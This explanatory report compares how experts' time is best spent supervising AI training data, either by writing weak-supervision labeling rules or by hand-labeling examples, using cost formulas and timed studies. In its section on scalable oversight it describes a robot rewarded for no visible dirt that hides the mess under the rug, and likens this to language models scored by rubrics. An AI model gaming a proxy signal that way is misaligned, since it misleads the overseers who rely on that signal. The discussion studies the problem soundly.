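# Expert Rules or Expert Labels: Which Makes Better Use of Scarce Time for Supervising AI Training Data

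## What does it mean to write rules instead of labels?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples that already have the right answer, called a label, attached. A program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, for example, learns from X-rays that somebody has already sorted. Deep neural networks need tens of thousands to millions of labeled examples to perform at their best, according to Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) in *Snorkel*. Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cheap Learning* that far fewer are needed when the model has already learned from a large body of general text. Even then, somebody has to label the examples used to test whether the model works.

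Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a cat, but it takes an expert to tell whether a scan shows early pneumonia or whether a court would enforce a contract clause, and those experts have patients and clients waiting. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists AI training work at up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Projects also pay for relabeling. Ratner and colleagues observed that teams keep changing their minds about what counts as a positive case, and each change sends the experts back to examples they had already labeled.

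An expert can produce more training data per hour by writing rules instead of labeling examples one at a time. A rule is a general instruction for assigning labels or scores to many examples, and a computer applies it to the whole collection. The rule can be a few lines of code or, now that language models can follow written instructions, a sentence of plain English.

### One task, two ways to spend an hour

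In drug safety, for example, researchers want to collect the many medical journal reports of chemicals causing diseases in a database. Doing this by hand is costly and cannot keep up with the growth of the literature, according to *Chemical-induced disease relation extraction with various linguistic features*. The standard hand-labeled collection for this task covers only the titles and abstracts of 1,500 articles, and it draws on an existing database that took decades to build.

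Each item to label is a pair of one chemical and one disease that appear in the same sentence, and the label records whether, according to the sentence, the chemical causes the disease. One sentence can contain several pairs with different labels. In the Snorkel paper's example, magnesium appears with both "quadriplegic" and "preeclampsia" (a disorder of pregnancy), and the correct label is yes for the first pair and no for the second.

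An expert can spend an hour reading pairs and labeling them one at a time. If each pair takes thirty seconds, which is a guess, the hour yields 120 labels, and the 8,272 training pairs that Ratner and colleagues worked with would take about 69 hours. These are clean labels, meaning that a person judged each example and everyone afterwards treats the answer as correct, though it may be wrong. According to *Chemical-induced disease relation extraction via convolutional neural network*, nobody knows how often two annotators would agree on the chemical-disease relations in the standard collection. The nearest available figure is 77% agreement on a related task, labeling interactions between chemicals and genes.

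The expert can instead spend the hour writing labeling functions. A labeling function is a rule written as a small program that either labels an example or abstains. In the Snorkel paper's example, the program checks whether "causes" appears between the names of the chemical and the disease. If it does and the chemical comes first, the label is yes. If the disease comes first, the label is no, because the causation runs the other way. If the word is missing, the program abstains. The function takes eight lines of Python. Such a crude rule is usable because it can abstain, so the expert only has to be mostly right about the sentences that contain the word and can leave the rest to other rules.

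A rule can match keywords, but it can also look up a pair in a reference database or use another classifier's output. To detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, Castro-González and colleagues wrote a rule based only on length. Some abusers repeat a phrase until they hit the character limit, so the rule counts an overly long comment as an attack. Someone who knows how online abuse works can write that rule in a minute. Conveying the same knowledge through individual labels would take many suitable examples, and the model would still have to learn what they had in common.

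### From votes to a trained model

Experts usually write a dozen or several dozen rules, and the computer runs all of them on every example. This produces weak labels, which are quick to produce but sometimes wrong. Training a model on them is called weak supervision.

The table below shows the results of applying three rules to five pairs. The first four sentences are invented; the fifth is a real one quoted in the Snorkel paper. The "causes" rule is the one above. The "treat" rule returns no whenever the sentence contains "treated" or "treatment", because a drug doctors give for a disease is probably not its cause. The database rule returns yes if a reference work lists the chemical as a cause of the disease; suppose it lists only the pairs in sentences 1 and 3. A dash means the rule abstains.

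| | Sentence | Right answer | "Causes" rule | "Treat" rule | Database rule | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cisplatin causes kidney failure in some patients. | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 2 | Doctors treated the boy's epilepsy with valproate. | no | – | no | – | no |
| 3 | Lithium treatment causes hypothyroidism in some patients. | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | The trial found no evidence that zinc causes migraine. | no | yes | – | – | yes |
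| 5 | Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration. | yes | – | – | – | none |
| | **Coverage** | | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| | **Precision** | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |

Coverage is the share of examples on which a rule does not abstain. The "causes" rule votes on three of the five sentences, so its coverage is 60%. Precision is the share of a rule's votes that are correct. Two of the three votes are correct, so the rule's precision is 67%. Both measures also apply to the whole set of rules. At least one rule votes on four of the five sentences, so joint coverage is 80%. Three of the four merged labels are correct, so their precision is 75%.

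The rules disagree on sentence 3 because "treatment" triggered a rule written for a different kind of sentence. A label model resolves such disagreements by merging the votes of several rules into one label per example. The simplest label model is a majority vote, which gives the right answer here by two to one. A more elaborate one estimates how accurate each rule is and gives the better rules more weight. Snorkel, the software that the paper describes, does this without clean labels, using the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the rules, and outputs a probability that the answer is yes.

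Sentence 4 is worse because the only rule that voted was wrong, so merging votes can't correct the label. The rule will also mislabel other sentences that say there is no evidence that a drug causes a disease, unless the expert notices and adds a rule for negation.

No rule voted on sentence 5, so only the last stage, the end model, can classify it. The end model is an ordinary classifier, such as a neural network, that trains on the merged labels and can then classify examples that no rule covers. Ratner and colleagues wrote 33 rules for this task, and all 33 abstained on the magnesium sentence, yet the network trained on their merged votes correctly marked it as a true case. It could do so because the sentences that the rules did label contain many words besides the ones that triggered the rules. If phrases like "after administration" appear often enough in sentences labeled yes, the network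 can learn to associate them with a yes and use them to classify sentences that lack "causes".

On the chemical-disease task, the merged votes of the rules alone found 30.4% of the true cases, and the end model found 54.3%. This share is called recall. Precision, the share of yes answers that were correct, fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. Researchers usually combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum and is high only if both are. F1 rose from 38.5 to 45.3, so the end model improved the results on balance. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here. Only about a quarter of the pairs are true cases, so a model that always answered no would be right about three-quarters of the time without finding any of them.

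The end model can even take a different kind of input from the rules. In another Snorkel experiment, the rules were applied to radiologists' written reports, and the resulting labels were used to train a classifier of the X-ray images themselves.

Real rule sets are patchier than the toy example. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets for comparing weak supervision methods, includes 33 chemical-disease rules applied to 8,430 training pairs. The average rule covers 6.27% of the pairs, or about 530, but together the rules cover 90.72%. Their average precision is 75.27%, so a typical rule is wrong about one time in four. About half of an average rule's votes conflict with another rule's vote, so the label model has many conflicts to resolve.

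Writing rules still requires some clean labels. Snorkel's users had one small labeled set for trying out their rules and a separate one for the final test. Both were far smaller than a training set, but labeling them took hours of expert time.

### Why this is a question about overseeing AI

AI safety researchers call this shortage the problem of scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five research problems and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot should leave the office in a state its user would be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours to inspect every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper suggests using limited oversight time more efficiently, for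 instance by combining a few thorough judgments with frequent readings of an imperfect proxy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses rules as a form of distant supervision, in which people provide information about a system's decisions in bulk or noisy hints about the right evaluation. Its example is DeepDive, a system whose users write rules "that each generate many weak labels". The paper leaves open how to apply such methods to agents. They were developed for fixed collections of text, while an agent that acts in the world gets its feedback interactively, from situations that its earlier actions helped to bring about.

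They also warned that these easily obtained signals "don't perfectly track what we care about". The mismatch is more dangerous when a system is trained to score well on the signal. A robot rewarded when no dirt is visible can do very well by hiding the mess under the rug. "No visible dirt" is a rule in the sense used here, a general instruction that scores every run without anyone looking. The chemical-disease task is safer in this respect because the sentences in medical journals don't change in response to a keyword rule. A language model is much more like the robot when its training reward comes from a rubric, a list of plain-language criteria for scoring its answers.

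The term's meaning has changed since 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both the original definition and a 2022 definition from Bowman and colleagues, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A pharmacologist could label all 8,272 pairs given enough weeks, but more time would not help a judge who cannot follow a system's work. Rules are a plausible answer to a shortage of expert time. They look less promising when the expert cannot judge the work, because someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will struggle to write down the difference.

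Partial knowledge is still useful in labeling. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say that it is not cardiovascular. They calculate that, on four-option questions with an AI system that is right 80% of the time, it takes 3.5 such rejections to measure the system's accuracy as precisely as one full answer would. But the specialist still has to judge each case individually, which writing rules is meant to avoid.

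One claim for rules is that they multiply an expert's effort. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proved a version of this in *Data Programming*, the paper that introduced the method behind Snorkel. They showed that, under certain conditions, a fixed set of rules keeps improving the end model as unlabeled examples are added, at the same rate as additional hand labels would. Unlabeled sentences cost almost nothing, so the training set can grow without more work from the expert. In the simplest version of the proof, the rules make their errors independently, each covers 30% to 50% of the examples, and each is right 80% to 90% of the time. The paper describes these ranges as arbitrary but roughly in line with its authors' experience. The 33 chemical-disease rules in WRENCH fall short on both coverage and precision. The proof also doesn't measure how much an hour of rule writing is worth in practice,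 which is why the Snorkel team also ran a user study with biomedical researchers.

The second claim is that rules multiply an expert's mistakes. Castro-González and colleagues imagine sorting international news by country with keywords, so that "Canberra" means Australia and "Boston" means the United States. But Boston is also a town in Lincolnshire, England. A person labeling by hand who slips on one article about the English town spoils one label and may well get the next one right, while the keyword rule mislabels every such article. Because this error is systematic, meaning it recurs on every example of a certain kind, the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the number of articles collected.

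## Why might an hour of rule writing go further than an hour of labeling?

A rule labels every example it matches, whether there are fifty or five million, so it spreads its correct answers as well as its mistakes. How much time this saves depends mostly on how long it takes to label one example by hand, how many unlabeled examples there are and how often the rules are wrong. A team can roughly estimate all three before committing to an approach.

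### Counting labels

An expert who labels by hand for a total time B and spends time t on each label produces B/t labels. In their Snorkel user study, Ratner and colleagues represented a day of hand labeling as seven hours at 10 seconds a label, which gives 2,520 labels. Ten seconds was the average time crowd workers took to decide whether a sentence in a news article described two people as married, which is an easy judgment compared with most expert work.

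The expert has to learn to write rules, write them and check them against examples with known answers. If all of that fits into the budget, the rules yield c × N weak labels, where c is the joint coverage of the rules and N is the number of unlabeled examples in the pool. An expert who spends the seven hours on rules that cover 60% of a million examples gets 600,000 weak labels. If another million similar examples turn up next month, the same rules will label about 600,000 of them with no further work from the expert.

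The table repeats the calculation for a slower labeling task and a smaller pool.

| Time per label | Examples in the pool | Clean labels from seven hours | Weak labels from rules with 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000,000 | 2,520 | 600,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,000,000 | 84 | 600,000 |
| 10 seconds | 3,000 | 2,520 | 1,800 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 84 | 1,800 |

The advantage disappears in the third row, where the rules produce fewer labels than the expert would have, and some of those labels are wrong. Another 80 minutes of hand labeling would finish the whole pool. If each label took five minutes, labeling the same pool would take 250 hours, so rules would still look attractive even with only 3,000 examples.

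Real projects vary just as widely. *SepLL* (Stephan, Kougia and Roth, 2022) lists eight text collections that researchers use to compare weak supervision methods. In one, nine rules cover 69% of 96,000 news articles, producing about 66,000 weak labels. At 10 seconds each, the same number of hand labels would take 184 hours. Another collection has 164 rules for only 1,749 sentences. Labeling all the sentences by hand at the same pace would take just under five hours, so the rules would save time only if each took less than two minutes to write.

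A large pool of unlabeled examples can make up for poor coverage. In one project in the data programming paper, Ratner and colleagues used seven rules to find interactions between genes in scientific articles. The rules covered only 7.7% of about 1.7 million candidates, but they still produced 129,000 weak labels.

Those seven rules may have taken much longer than a day to write. They came from an earlier system, and according to the paper, such systems often took weeks or more of expert time to tune. In two 40-hour weeks, a person labeling an example every 10 seconds would produce 28,800 clean labels. If the rules took that long, they would be ahead by about four to one, compared with about fifty to one if they took seven hours.

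Learning time matters most on a first project. In the Snorkel user study, the seven-hour day consisted of 4.5 hours of instruction and 2.5 hours of rule writing. Someone who already knows the software can skip the instruction, and 2.5 hours is enough time to label only 900 examples by hand.

### What is a weak label worth?

These counts overstate the gain because they treat a weak label as equal to a clean one. The standard correction comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). The paper gives the example of a customs officer who learns to recognize smugglers by searching travelers' luggage. A search occasionally misses hidden contraband, so some of the officer's labels are wrong. In the paper's model, each traveler's label has a probability e, below one half, of being wrong, independently of the others.

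If e is 0.2, even a perfect classifier will disagree with 20% of the labels. A classifier that is wrong about 10% of the examples will disagree with 26% of them: 8% where it is wrong and the label is right, and 18% where it is right and the label is wrong. The two classifiers are then 6 percentage points apart, instead of the 10 they would be with clean labels. In general, random errors shrink the gap between a better and a worse classifier by a factor of 1 − 2e.

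The better classifier still comes out ahead on average, but it takes more data to see this. As in an opinion poll, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples. In general, the data needed grows by about 1/(1 − 2e)². Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full formula. To choose from H candidate classifiers and end up with one whose error is below a, except with probability d, it is enough to have

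2 ln(2H/d) / (a²(1 − 2e)²)

examples. This number is sufficient but not always necessary, so the discount it implies is approximate.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) expresses the same factor as an exchange rate, in which n labels with random errors are worth n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. At e = 0.2, the 600,000 weak labels are worth about 216,000 clean labels. At e = 0.1 they are worth 384,000, and at e = 0.4 only 24,000. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026), a study of AI-generated labels for medical images, instead measures the share of the information in a clean label that survives the errors. For a task with equally many yes and no cases and e = 0.2, that share is 28%, so the 600,000 labels are worth about 167,000 clean ones. By either measure, the labels from the rules are worth far more than 2,520 clean labels.

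The exchange rate also gives a break-even pool size. Rules and hand labels come out even when

N = B / (t × c × (1 − 2e)²).

With seven hours, 60% coverage and e = 0.2, that is about 11,700 examples if each label takes 10 seconds and about 390 if each takes five minutes. If writing the rules takes only 2.5 hours, the 10-second figure drops to about 4,200.

The chemical-disease task from the previous section falls within this range. The 33 rules in WRENCH produce about 7,650 weak labels. If these are as accurate as the average rule, which is right about 75% of the time, each is worth about a quarter of a clean label, and together they are worth about 1,950. At the guessed thirty seconds per pair, an expert could label that many pairs by hand in about 16 hours. Writing and checking the rules therefore saves time if it takes less than half an hour per rule. Half an hour seems like enough for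 a rule that checks for the word "causes", but is less likely to be enough for one that needs several rounds of testing.

All of this assumes that the errors are random. With a million examples and 60% coverage, the formula favors the rules over 2,520 clean labels even if the rules are wrong 46% of the time. That is not believable for real rules, because their errors aren't random. Stephan and colleagues point out that a rule's errors depend on the input by definition, since the rule responds to what is in the text. In Xu and colleagues' model, weak labels lose further value when similar examples share the same errors. A correlation of 0.5 between errors halves their value, and systematic errors also set a minimum error rate for the end model that more weak labels cannot lower.

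Many weakly labeled examples are also near-duplicates, because each rule finds one kind of example. The "causes" rule finds only sentences containing "causes", and by the hundred-thousandth, the network has little left to learn from them. A person labeling a random sample would also find phrasings that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as "after magnesium administration". No simple formula gives the size of this loss, but it makes 216,000 better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

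Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, give direct evidence that the number of weak labels is a misleading measure of their value. Before training, they discarded some of the weakly labeled data and kept the examples whose labels looked most reliable, judging by whether similar examples had the same label. This raised accuracy on benchmark tasks by up to 19 percentage points. If every weak label were worth the same fixed fraction of a clean one, discarding some could only have lowered accuracy.

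More labels also help only up to a point. If the avoidable part of a model's error falls with the square root of the number of examples, going from 2,520 examples to 216,000, an 86-fold increase, cuts that part only about ninefold. A model that has already learned from a lot of general text may need so few labels that little avoidable error remains after the first 2,520.

### Does a bigger pool keep helping?

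The exchange rate assumes that the rules' error rates are known. Snorkel has to estimate them from the rules' votes alone, and a larger pool of data would help little if those estimates stayed poor as it grew. The theorem in the data programming paper by Ratner and colleagues shows that, under its conditions, both the accuracy estimates and the end model keep improving as the pool grows.

With both weak supervision and hand labeling, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

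In the paper's simplest version, the number of unlabeled examples that suffices is

(356/ε²) × log(m/3ε),

where m is the number of rules. With 2,000 rules, estimating their accuracies to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 313,000 examples, and getting to within 5 points takes about 1.35 million. This version applies only to sets of at least 2,000 rules, many more than any of the paper's own projects had. The appendix covers smaller sets. The numbers are guarantees, so a real project may need much less data.

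The simplest version of the proof also assumes that each rule has a fixed chance of voting and a fixed chance of being right when it votes, in addition to the independent errors and the ranges of coverage and accuracy mentioned earlier. A second theorem allows rules to depend on each other, provided that the label model includes the right dependencies. The user can supply these, for example by marking two rules as near-copies or one rule as a correction of another.

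A stronger assumption is that once the votes are known, reading the sentence would not help anyone guess the label. This fails for the invented sentence about zinc and migraine, where the "causes" rule votes yes but any reader can see from the words "no evidence" that the vote is wrong. The guarantee does not cover systematic errors of this kind. Taken literally, the assumption also fails for the magnesium sentence, on which all 33 rules abstained but the neural network still found the right answer. Weak supervision can therefore do better or worse than the theorem's guarantee.

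The end model in the proof is also a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the text and is much simpler than the neural networks that Snorkel's users train. The training procedure has to come close to the best such classifier, and a larger pool doesn't make up for any shortfall.

Rule writers probably violate the independence assumption more often than any other. Ratner and colleagues saw many Snorkel users write several versions of the same text pattern, or rules that drew on overlapping databases. In their extreme example, five of ten rules always vote identically and are right only half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence estimates accuracy from agreement, so it rates the five identical rules as always right and the good rules as right only half the time. Snorkel includes a method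 for detecting such correlations from the votes, which takes about 15 seconds for 100 rules and 10,000 examples.

The theorem describes how fast error falls, and it doesn't show that unlabeled examples are as useful as the same number of labeled ones. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) measured the difference on a real weak supervision task where the rules were probably correlated but nobody knew exactly how. With equal amounts of data, the method that used labeled examples reached an F1 of 71.79, and the standard method using unlabeled examples reached 64.81. Correcting for the unmodeled correlations raised the unlabeled method's score to 68.12, which closed about half the gap. Unlabeled examples are usually so much easier to get that a project can make up for some of the difference by using more of them, but more examples won't fix a wrong assumption about how the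 rules depend on each other.

### When the definition changes

Rules also have an advantage when a team changes its definition of a positive case after the first round of labeling. The expert edits the affected rules, and the computer runs them all again. This advantage depends little on the size of the pool.

Suppose the drug safety team decides that a chemical that makes an existing disease worse now counts as causing it. The rule writer adds "worsens" and "aggravates" to a rule and reruns the rules on the set. The hand labeler can keep every yes, because the new definition is broader, but has to reread every no. In the Snorkel team's training set, that is about 6,200 of the 8,272 pairs, or 52 hours at thirty seconds each. If the drug safety team narrows the definition instead, the labeler has to recheck only the 2,000 or so yes labels, which takes about 17 hours. So a change of definition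 seldom invalidates all the hand labels, but even the shorter revision takes two working days, and the team may change the definition again.

People can also reuse rules after the original project ends, for instance by translating the keywords into another language. However, a rule that looks up pairs in a reference database is harder to revise, because it relies on the database's definition of "causes". The expert can drop that rule or write another to override it, but cannot edit decades of other people's entries.

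The clean labels used to check the rules also go out of date. The Snorkel team's set for this task had 888 pairs. Rereading them at thirty seconds each would take more than seven hours, probably much longer than editing the rules.

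## What happened when people were timed at both tasks?

The break-even estimates so far rest on guesses about how fast people write rules and how good those rules are. Researchers have seldom tested these guesses by timing people, and some who did had no hand labelers for comparison. *Data Programming by Demonstration* (2020), for example, gave data scientists 30 minutes per task but compared only two ways of writing rules. In the two studies that come closest to a direct comparison, labeling did better in the one from 2000 and rule writing did better in the one from 2017.

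### Marking noun phrases

Ngai and Yarowsky (2000), in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, asked computer science students to help build a program that marks base noun phrases, which are noun phrases that contain no smaller noun phrase. In "The man ran", the program should put brackets around "The man". It should split "New York Friday" into two phrases and include "about" in the brackets around "about $5". Brill and Ngai had already shown that people's rules could match a leading learning program on this task, but they had not measured how many hours people spent.

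Seven graduate students labeled sentences. None had formal training in linguistics, and two were not native speakers of English. They used active learning, in which the model chooses which examples a person labels next. The software trained three models on different parts of the labeled sentences, ran them on the unlabeled ones and picked the 50 sentences on which the models disagreed most. After a student labeled those, the software retrained the models and picked another 50, for ten rounds in total. A round took 17 minutes on average, so 500 sentences took just under three hours, or about 20 seconds each. In a separate simulation, choosing sentences this way roughly halved the labeled text needed to reach a given score.

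Another 17 students wrote rules in the form of text patterns. A typical rule puts brackets around a word like "the", any adjectives after it and the nouns that follow. The rules ran in order, so a later rule could move or split brackets placed by an earlier one. The students spent 1.5 to 9 hours on this, with an average of 5. Both groups started with the same 100 correctly marked sentences. The labelers' software trained on them, and the rule writers used them to test their rules.

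Ngai and Yarowsky then compared all seven labelers with only the six best rule writers, all of them native speakers. The labelers still had a higher average F1 at every amount of time spent. At 100 minutes the difference was significant at p < 0.02, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. It remained significant at p < 0.05 up to at least 2.5 hours. After that, the rule writers' scores varied too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

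The 100 marked sentences explain part of the early lead. The learning program could train on them before the student had labeled anything, while a rule writer had to read them and think of patterns. A project that already has some clean labels would have the same head start, but a project with none would first have to pay someone to make them.

The labelers made errors themselves, scoring between 83.9 and 92.9 F1 against the reference answers on 100 test sentences. Models trained on their labels scored nearly as well as they did. Faster labelers tended to produce worse models from the same number of sentences, but they were much more competitive per minute of work because they finished sooner.

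The paper also has a cost model, which amounts to

cost = D + 100x + T(w + m).

Here D is the cost of developing the software, x is the cost of each of the 100 starting sentences, T is the number of hours worked, w is the hourly wage and m is the hourly cost of computing. The paper treats D as already paid and sets the wage at $12 for both groups. Computing costs 24 cents an hour for labeling and 12 cents for rule writing. Five hours of labeling therefore cost $61.20 and five hours of rule writing cost $60.60, each plus the same 100x. At equal wages, the method that needs fewer hours is almost always cheaper.

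Wages may not be equal, though. Ngai and Yarowsky point out that rule writers need programming skills as well as knowledge of the language, so they are harder to find and probably cost more. A lawyer or doctor who cannot program would need to work with a programmer, so the project would pay two people for every hour of rule writing.

The experiment provides limited evidence about weak supervision because the students' rules marked the test sentences directly, and no model was trained on their output. A phrase that matched none of the patterns stayed unmarked, since there was no end model that could have recognized it from context.

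Some of the paper's practical objections to rules also depend on this setup. A rule writer had to consider how each new rule would interact with all the earlier ones, and two people's ordered lists were very hard to combine. Labeling functions vote separately, so a team can pool them almost as easily as it can pool labels. The objection about skill still applies, as does the observation that rule writers' results varied much more than labelers'.

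### Finding married couples in the news

Ratner and colleagues ran the Snorkel user study at a two-day workshop for biomedical researchers. They invited 15 people from 33 team applications, choosing those with strong project proposals and little or no experience with Snorkel. All could program in Python, but 40% had little or no exposure to machine learning. One participant declined to write rules, which left 14 to score.

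The participants had 2.5 hours to write labeling functions, or rules, that decide whether a sentence in a news article describes two people as married. They also had skeleton code and a small set of labeled examples. The median participant wrote 10 rules, and the median rule was two lines long. That is about 15 minutes per rule, half the break-even time estimated earlier for the chemical-disease task, although rules about marriage are probably easier to write. An end model then trained on the rules' merged votes.

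For the hand-labeling comparison, Ratner and colleagues used labels that crowd workers had already produced for the same task, since nobody at the workshop labeled by hand. They drew 15 random samples of 2,500 labels, each representing the seven-hour day of labeling described earlier, and trained a model on each sample.

| F1 of the resulting models | Participants' rules | Seven hours of hand labels |
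|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the models trained on hand labels. The spread among participants was twice as wide as among the samples. As in the noun phrase study, results depended heavily on who wrote the rules.

The low scorers tended to neglect rules for the "no" answer. Only 8.3% of the pairs in the training set were married, so the model mostly had to learn what an unmarried pair looks like, but people find it unnatural to write down evidence that two people are not married. The best participants wrote one or two rules that labeled many pairs "no", plus several fairly accurate rules for "yes". They also tended to have an advanced degree, strong Python skills and some background in machine learning. Experience with text mining made no difference. Ratner and colleagues scored 54.2 on the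 same task with 11 rules of their own, so beginners have a lot of room to improve.

### Where "2.8 times faster" comes from

According to the original paper's abstract, experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times faster than with seven hours of hand labeling and raised predictive performance by an average of 45.5%. The 2.8 figure matches seven hours divided by 2.5 hours, so it leaves out the 4.5 hours of instruction and applies only to people who already know the software. Even for them, it doesn't show how much sooner rules reach a given level of quality, because nobody measured how long a hand labeler would need to reach a score of 30.4, which might be much longer than seven hours.

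The 45.5% is a relative gain, equal to 9.5 F1 points on a base of 20.9. Drawing 55 random samples instead of 15 raised the average for hand labels to 22.5, which would reduce the gain to about 35%. This is a better headline number than the speed figure because it counts the time rule writers spent on instruction, comparing a whole day of learning and writing rules with a whole day of labeling.

Random sampling weakened the baseline, because the 2,500 labels included only about 210 married couples for the model to learn from. Active learning, which Ngai and Yarowsky had used, might have found more informative pairs in the same time.

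In another respect, the comparison favored hand labeling, because three crowd workers voted on each pair and the majority decided. If the average of 10 seconds per label refers to a single worker's vote, a sample of 2,500 took about 21 hours of labor, and its labels were probably more accurate than those one person would have produced in seven hours.

The rule writers also had the help of a labeled set for trying out their rules, which the headline figures don't include. For this task, the set held 2,796 pairs, which would take nearly eight hours to label at 10 seconds each. If participants had access to all of it, they could use more clean labels than the hand-label models trained on.

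Finally, the task was to spot married couples in news stories, which takes no expertise. The workshop therefore showed that most of the scientists could learn to write rules quickly, but it didn't test whether rules save time on judgments that only a scientist can make. Such judgments usually take longer than 10 seconds, which favors rules, but an expert may also struggle to put them into two lines of code.

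### What other timed studies found

In both of these studies, different people did the labeling and the rule writing. In *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by randomly assigning 36 people with computer science backgrounds to four groups of nine. One group labeled by hand, one wrote Snorkel rules, and two used DALL, the researchers' own tool, which combines rules with active learning and suggestions from a language model.

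The first job was to decide whether each of 370 restaurant reviews was positive or negative about the food. The accuracy of the Snorkel group's labels rose quickly at first and then more slowly, while the hand labelers improved steadily and ended up more accurate. This fits the earlier arithmetic on small pools. Li and colleagues also scored the labels directly rather than a model trained on them, so no model could fill the gaps that the rules left.

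The second job had 10,000 short texts, too many to label by hand during the session. The DALL users reached 85% accuracy significantly faster than the others. But DALL users could also correct individual labels and had help from a language model, so the result doesn't show what rules can do alone.

A follow-up experiment on news articles suggests why rule writing stalls. Some participants could write rules but had no help choosing which examples to look at, and they complained that the tool kept showing them articles their rules already covered. The first few rules cover the obvious cases, and the writer then spends more and more time looking for cases they missed.

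Another solution is to have the same people try both methods. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) did this with five members of his research group and three collections of text: university web pages, messages about science and movie reviews. One version of his tool let them label only whole documents, and another also let them label single words, for instance by marking "inning" as a sign of baseball. A word label is about the simplest kind of rule. The software treats it as a hint, adding 50 to its count of "inning" in documents about baseball, so a document containing the word can still end up in another category.

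Each trial lasted six minutes. In 13 of the 15 combinations of person and collection, labeling both words and documents produced a clearly better classifier than labeling documents alone, even when active learning chose the documents. The other two showed no significant difference. One of those users labeled only four words. The other gave 71% of his word labels to a single category, which biased the classifier toward that category.

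Labeling a word took 3.2 seconds on average and labeling a document took 10.8 seconds, so six minutes is enough for about 110 words or 33 documents. The users mostly labeled words for the first three minutes and then moved on to documents, perhaps because they had run out of obvious words. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern of quick gains followed by a slowdown, but over a longer period. Six minutes is a very short trial, though, which favors a method that is most effective early on. Settles also let the users choose the order in which they tried the versions, so practice may have affected the results.

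Rules are similarly quick when a computer proposes them and a person only has to accept or reject them. In an image experiment in *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), users took 8.8 seconds to judge a proposed rule, after seeing a sample of the images it would label. That is about twice the 4.1 seconds they took to label one image, but far less than the 15 minutes per rule at the Snorkel workshop. An estimate of how many rules an expert can produce in an hour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of rules they are.

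Garrette and Baldridge (2013), in *Learning a Part-of-Speech Tagger from Two Hours of Annotation*, timed two graduate students in linguistics, one studying Kinyarwanda and the other Malagasy. The students helped build programs that tag each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. Each spent two hours listing the tags that common words can have and two hours tagging full sentences. An entry in the list is a rule because it applies wherever the word occurs. Both students then repeated the exercise in English. The table shows how many distinct word-tag pairs they produced.

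| Language | Linguist | Two hours on the word list | Two hours on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | A | 1,798 | 750 |
| Malagasy | B | 1,067 | 666 |
| English | A | 1,644 | 903 |
| English | B | 1,090 | 959 |

The word list produced between 1.1 and 2.4 times as many word-tag pairs as tagging sentences did, because nobody had to tag "the" again in every sentence. But tagged sentences also show how often a word takes each tag and which tags tend to follow one another, which a word list does not. The better use of two hours also depended on the person. In English, linguist A got through many more words on the list than B, while B tagged 107 sentences to A's 86.

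A larger dictionary does not guarantee a good tagger. Kann, Lacroix and Søgaard (2020), in *Weakly Supervised POS Taggers Perform Poorly on Truly Low-Resource Languages*, tested weakly supervised taggers on 15 low-resource languages. Given a realistic amount of material, even the best model tagged fewer than half the words correctly. Earlier evaluations had reported much better results, partly because they used large, nearly error-free dictionaries, which such languages are unlikely to have.

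*SciAnnotate* (2022) also found a tradeoff between speed and quality when five non-experts marked up descriptions of procedures in materials science. Labeling functions cut the time per document almost in half, but recall fell by 11.22% compared with marking by hand. Whether the time saved justifies the lower recall depends on how much a missed case matters.

The largest reported time savings come from medicine. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) trained models to flag abnormal chest and knee X-rays, bleeding on head scans, and seizure onset in recordings of brain activity. Clinicians spent less than eight hours on each task, mostly writing rules. Each task had 14 rules on average, and six of the chest X-ray rules also worked for knees.

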